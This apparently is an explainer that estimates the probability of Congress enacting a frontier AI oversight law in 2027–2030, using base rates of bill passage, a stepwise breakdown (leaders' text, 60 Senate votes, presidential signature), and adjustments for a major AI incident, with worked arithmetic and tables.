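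*The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reported that Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, admitted Republicans had "a big challenge ahead of us" but was confident of a deal. The article found some support for his confidence, because Republicans had reason to make concessions while they still controlled the House and negotiators could attach an agreement to the year-end defense bill. But Democrats wanted protections for workers, privacy and civil rights that the White House had left out, and Lieu thought his party should wait until it had more power. Eight months later, Democrats had won both chambers and there was still no deal.

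These insiders were also trying to influence the outcome. Kratsios was about to help lead the negotiations for the Republicans, and predicting failure would have given Democrats no reason to negotiate. Lieu helped decide whether Democrats would wait. Kennedy made his predictions to Everett and Gold while promoting his own narrow bill as the realistic choice. They knew more than most traders about what was happening in private, but their statements to reporters were only partly forecasts.

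Gold's September 10 report deserves a milder judgment because it called a bipartisan Senate bill the following week only possible, which could be true even if no bill appeared. But a forecast worded that way can hardly be wrong, so it deserves little credit for being right.

### What does a run of correct "no" forecasts prove?

Congress has never passed a frontier AI oversight law, so anyone who predicted "no" every year has a perfect record. A forecaster who gave a law a 1% chance of passing in 2025 did better than one who gave it 20%, but that is only weak evidence that the first estimate was more accurate. A year without a law was 99% likely if the true chance was 1%, and still 80% likely if it was 20%.

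Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally at first should therefore trust the first only slightly more after 2025, at about 55% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80)). After five such years in a row, the figure would be about 74% if the years were independent and the true chance never changed. The chance has probably changed a lot since 2025, because Congress now has detailed bills, public accidents to respond to and new majorities.

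The correct forecasts for 2025 also amount to little more than one test of accuracy, because RAND's crowd and Polymarket's traders were watching the same Congress in the same year. If Congress had passed a strict AI law that autumn, both would have been wrong.

RAND's crowd didn't mistake the many AI bills introduced in Congress and the heavy news coverage in 2025 for progress toward a law, which is still some evidence that it can avoid that error. We can't tell from this record whether the same people would notice in time that a bill was going to pass, because they have never had the chance.

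A site's forecasts for many different bills would be a better test. If its forecasters are reliable, about one in five of the bills they rate at 20% should become law, and about four in five of those they rate at 80%. The CLARITY Act, rated at 82% in February, would be one bill in that record. Its failure alone wouldn't prove the traders careless, since nearly one in five bills rated that high should fail. A long series of such failures would show that they put too much faith in bills with powerful supporters.

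## How can the evidence be turned into a probability?

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a law in 2027 or 2028 by starting with how often Congress has passed comparable laws, then adjusting for the bills, senators and president involved. The inputs in the calculations below are illustrative unless they come from a named source. Readers who disagree with an input can change it and redo the calculation.

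### What exactly is the event?

In the weak version of the event, Congress enacts any frontier AI oversight law between January 3, 2027 and January 3, 2029, even one that requires only incident reports or safety disclosures. In the strong version, the law also lets the government stop the release of a model.

Any law that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one, so a forecaster who gives the strong version a higher probability has made a mistake. A law counts from the date it is enacted, even if its duties begin later. Otherwise, people would argue about which forecasts were right if a law were signed in 2028 with rules due in 2030.

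### How often do bills become law?

Only about 1% of bills introduced in the 119th Congress have become law. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 public laws from the session that began in January 2025, and the National Archives' *Public Laws* lists 77 from the next session, up to November 23, 2026. House bill numbers had reached 10,960 by early November, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. Senate bill numbers had reached at least 4,668, according to the U.S. Senate's *Commonly Searched for Legislation (119th Congress)* (2026). That makes 149 laws from at least 15,628 bills.

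This 1% is a poor starting point for AI. It is the chance that a single bill becomes law, but members have introduced many AI bills and only one has to succeed. Most bills also never had the support of a leader or committee chair. On the other hand, many of the bills that passed were much easier to pass than an AI law would be. The laws of November 2026 include one on a Churchill museum and one giving North Carolina land for a veterans' home.

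The count also misses bills that pass inside other bills. Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson, who compared the texts of bills and laws over two decades, report in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* that about half of the bills that became law did so as part of another bill. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues find in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* that this is now the more common way to pass a bill. The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025* (2025) counts 61 laws that year but 196 enacted bills, 40 of them inside the defense authorization.

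Looking only at AI laws doesn't solve the problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 25 AI-related federal laws from 2016 through 2025, and none of them put a safety duty on frontier developers.

Bills that have already passed the House are a better comparison, because House Democrats will be able to pass an AI bill without Republican votes. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracks such bills through three Congresses, beginning in 2017. In each Congress, 28% became law on their own and another 7% to 12% became law as part of other bills. More than half died without any action in the Senate. But these figures include many bills that nobody opposed.

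*Polarized We Govern?* (Binder, 2014) counts only prominent issues, which leaves most of those out. It puts the success rate at 66% for 2001 and 2002 but only 29% for 2011 and 2012. Even 29% may be too high for AI. Binder counted a highway bill as a success although it ran for only two years and put off deciding how to pay for the roads, and an AI law would have to create something new rather than extend an existing program.

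If Democratic leaders declare AI a priority, Curry and Lee's data on majority parties become relevant. Under divided government, majorities got at least part of what they wanted on 51% of their priorities, according to LegBranch's *Divided government sometimes overperforms expectations*. However, leaders may choose priorities partly because they expect them to pass.

### How many Congresses did similar technology laws take?

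Members introduced the first spam bills in 1997, and Congress passed a law in 2003, in the fourth Congress to consider one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took two Congresses, and a law on cyberattack reporting took one. Congress failed to pass a general data-breach law in any of the eight Congresses from 2003 through 2018, or a broad privacy law in the three from 2019 through 2024. Counting each Congress as one attempt at each law, that makes three laws in 18 attempts, or 17% per Congress.

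Three of the seven attempts on fairly narrow subjects became law (43%), compared with none of the 11 on broad subjects. Journal of Cyber Policy's *What the Newly Signed US Cyber-Incident Law Means for Security* similarly notes that the reporting law passed while a comprehensive data-breach law remained stalled. This suggests that the weak version of an AI law is much more likely to pass than the strong one.

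The 43% is probably too high, because narrow bills that never pass are easy to forget. Adding one narrow subject that failed in seven Congresses would halve it to 21%. A broad law still has some chance despite 11 failures. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 13, or 8%.

| Comparison | Success rate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
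| All bills, 2025–26 | About 1% | Most had no serious backing |
| Technology subjects, per Congress | 17% | Five hand-picked subjects |
| Prominent issues, 2011–12 (Binder) | 29% | Includes temporary fixes |
| Bills passed by the House (Volden and Wiseman) | 35–40% | Includes many uncontroversial bills |
| Majority priorities under divided government (LegBranch) | 51% | Includes partial successes |

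A reasonable starting range for the weak version is therefore about 15% to 40%.

### Breaking passage into steps

The forecaster can now make a separate estimate by dividing an AI bill's path to becoming law into three steps. Democratic leaders and committee chairs in both chambers must agree on a text, the Senate must find 60 votes for it, and President Trump must sign it or Congress must override his veto. The first step can include House passage, since Democrats will have votes to spare there.

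Each step after the first assumes the earlier ones have happened. These inputs also assume that no major AI accident occurs during the Congress.

| Step | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree on a text | 50% | 30% |
| Senate finds 60 votes, given a text | 70% | 40% |
| Signature or override, given passage | 60% | 30% |
| **All three** | **21%** | **3.6%** |

Democrats will need only four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but they still disagree about preemption and how far a law should go. Research quoted in Hot Air's *The curse of one-party control of government* (2021) found that the filibuster caused only a third of majority parties' failures under unified government since 1993. A forecaster who considers only the 60 votes may therefore overlook the harder step of agreeing on the text.

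The 70% estimate for the Senate combines two routes. Suppose a separate bill has a 55% chance of getting 60 votes and, if it fails, there is a one-in-three chance that negotiators put its text into a defense or spending bill that passes. The total is then 70% (0.55 + 0.45 × ⅓). Leaving out the second route would reduce the chance of a weak law from 21% to 16.5%.

The cyberattack-reporting law passed inside a spending bill three months after negotiators dropped it from a defense bill, so a forecaster who had ruled it out at that point would have been wrong. The sponsors had changed it in the meantime. EDUCAUSE's *Good news on cyber incident reporting bill* notes that the final law left out universities, which the defense-bill version would have covered.

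**The president.** Trump's record in 2026 is weak evidence for this step. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) shows no vetoes from January through August, but Republicans controlled both chambers and had little reason to send him bills he disliked. Democrats may send him several such bills. The 60% is based on the assumption that they write a mild bill to win his signature, so it would be far too high for a bill written to provoke a veto.

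The last two steps together give a weak bill a 42% chance of becoming law once its text exists, slightly above the 35% to 40% for House-passed bills. That seems defensible, because leaders in both chambers would already support the bill, while most House-passed bills that fail never get attention from the Senate.

### Which step matters most?

Halving any one of the three inputs halves the result, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. The next table shows how changing each input on its own affects the result for the weak version.

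| Input | Low and high values | Chance of a law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a text | 30% to 70% | 13% to 29% | 17 points |
| 60 votes in the Senate | 50% to 85% | 15% to 26% | 11 points |
| Signature or override | 30% to 90% | 11% to 32% | 21 points |

Trump's decision matters most here because it has the widest range. Better information about what he would sign would improve the forecast more than another count of senators. Someone who is more certain about Trump but less certain about Democratic unity would rank these factors differently.

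The chance is 4.5% if all three inputs take their low values and 54% if all take their high values. Those extremes are more likely than they look, because the inputs tend to rise and fall together. If Trump announced that he wanted an AI law, for example, Republican senators would find it easier to vote for one and Democrats would know what kind of bill to write.

The steps also show how to update the forecast. If Schumer, Jeffries and the committee chairs publish an agreed text, the probability of the first step becomes 100% and the chance of a law doubles to 42%. If the Senate then passes the text, the chance rises to 60%. A speech in favor of regulation changes the forecast only if it makes one of the remaining steps more likely.

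### Why must each step assume the ones before it?

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied the chances together to get less than 2%. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* explains that the stages were not independent, because a candidate who survives one may be stronger at the next. After Trump had passed four, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

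Someone forecasting an AI bill could make the same error. Suppose they put the chance that the leaders agree on a text at 50%, the chance that 60 senators would support an unspecified AI bill today at 40%, and the chance that Trump would sign one at 30%. The product is only 6%. But the leaders would probably agree only on a text they thought could pass, and a bill with 60 votes would already have some Republican support. The forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that 60 senators would support a text the leaders had agreed on, and the chance that Trump would sign it if they did. If those chances are 70% and 60%, the product is 21%.

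Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, calls Silver's mistake the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". He also warns that people avoid very high probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. If a forecaster divided the path of an AI bill into ten steps and gave each an 80% chance, the bill's estimated chance of passing would be 11%.

The method is safer with few steps, a list of alternative routes and a base rate to compare with the answer. Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use it goes too far. Several people who replied to the post disagreed with him, including one who recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament used the method all the time.

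### Adding a major incident

The 21% assumed no major incident. To include the possibility of one, the forecaster needs three numbers: *h*, the chance of a major incident during the Congress; *q1*, the chance of a law if one happens; and *q0*, the chance if none does. The overall chance is:

P = h × q1 + (1 − h) × q0

Suppose that "major" means that an AI system kills people or cuts off an essential service for at least a day, and that *h* is 30%. An incident might raise the chances of the three steps for a weak law to 75%, 85% and 80%, which multiply to 51%. The overall chance is then 30% (0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.21). For the strong version, the chances after an incident might be 50%, 60% and 50%, which multiply to 15%, and the overall chance is then 7%.

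The effect of *h* depends on the gap between *q1* and *q0*. Here the gap is 30 points, so each extra 10 points on *h* adds 3 points to the chance of a weak law. That chance would be 24% if *h* were 10%, and 39% if *h* were 60%. Someone who thinks Trump would block a law even after a disaster should put *q1* close to *q0*, in which case the likelihood of a disaster hardly matters.

Binder's figures contain a real example of such a gap. Of the 35 most prominent issues in the Congress of 2001 and 2002, eight came directly from the September 11 attacks. Congress acted on all eight, but on just over half of the other 27. Still, 100% would be much too high for *q1*, because the attacks killed almost 3,000 people, no domestic industry lobbied to protect the attackers, and several of the eight issues would not have existed without the attacks.

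An incident also has to happen early enough. For the five disasters that led to safety laws, the median time from disaster to law was eight and a half months. If an AI law took that long, an incident in the last eight and a half months of the Congress, about 35% of its length, would come too late. If an early incident raises the chance of a weak law to 51% and a late one leaves it at 21%, the average *q1* is about 40%, and the overall chance falls from 30% to 27%.

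The definition of an incident has to stay the same throughout. If it were loose enough to include the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, *h* might be 90%, but *q1* would have to be much lower, since that break-in had not produced a law by early December. A forecaster who took *h* from the loose definition and *q1* from the strict one would get 48% (0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.21), which is far too high.

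A forecaster can also easily count the July break-in twice. It has already made senators more interested in a law, and the 70% for the Senate step includes that interest. A forecaster can still use the break-in as evidence that further accidents are likely, which affects *h*, but treating it as the major incident in the formula would count its effect on senators again.

Public opinion raises the same problem. An accident would change votes in Congress partly by making voters angry, and the higher inputs after an incident already include that anger. Adding 10 points for the accident and another 10 for voters' anger would count the same effect twice. Similarly, someone who starts from a market price should not raise it for news that traders had already seen.

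### What is the chance over two Congresses?

If the Congress that begins in 2027 fails, the one that begins in 2029 can try again. The chance that at least one of them passes a law is:

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Here *p1* is the chance that the 2027–28 Congress passes a law, and *p2* is the chance that the 2029–30 Congress does if the earlier one has not. If both are 30%, the chance that either Congress passes one is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Adding them to get 60% would be wrong, because *p2* applies only if the first Congress fails to pass a law.

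A failure in the first Congress would also be evidence about how strong the opposition is, so *p2* shouldn't simply be 30% again. Suppose opposition is equally likely to be weak, giving each Congress a 50% chance of passing a law, or strong, giving each a 10% chance. The average is 30%. Failure is more likely if opposition is strong, so after one failure the chance that opposition is weak drops from 50% to 36% (0.25 ÷ 0.70). That makes *p2* about 24%, and the chance of a law over both Congresses 47%.

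This example assumes that nothing else changes, but a new president will take office in January 2029 and could quickly sign a bill that Trump had vetoed. The probability therefore also depends on how the bill failed.

With the inputs above and a 30% chance of a major incident, 61% of failures occur because leaders don't agree on a text, 20% because the Senate lacks 60 votes, and 19% because of the president. The figures for 2029–30 in the last column are illustrative and include the possibility of a new incident.

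| Why the weak version failed in 2027–28 | Share of failures | Chance of a law in 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed text | 61% | 25% |
| Too few Senate votes | 20% | 30% |
| Veto | 19% | 60% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the shares, gives a *p2* of about 33%, so the chance of a weak law by January 2031 is 53% (1 − 0.7 × 0.67). For the strong version, a *p1* of 7% and a *p2* of 12% give a chance of 18%. If there is a failure, forecasters will know by January 2029 which kind it was and can then use that row instead of the average.
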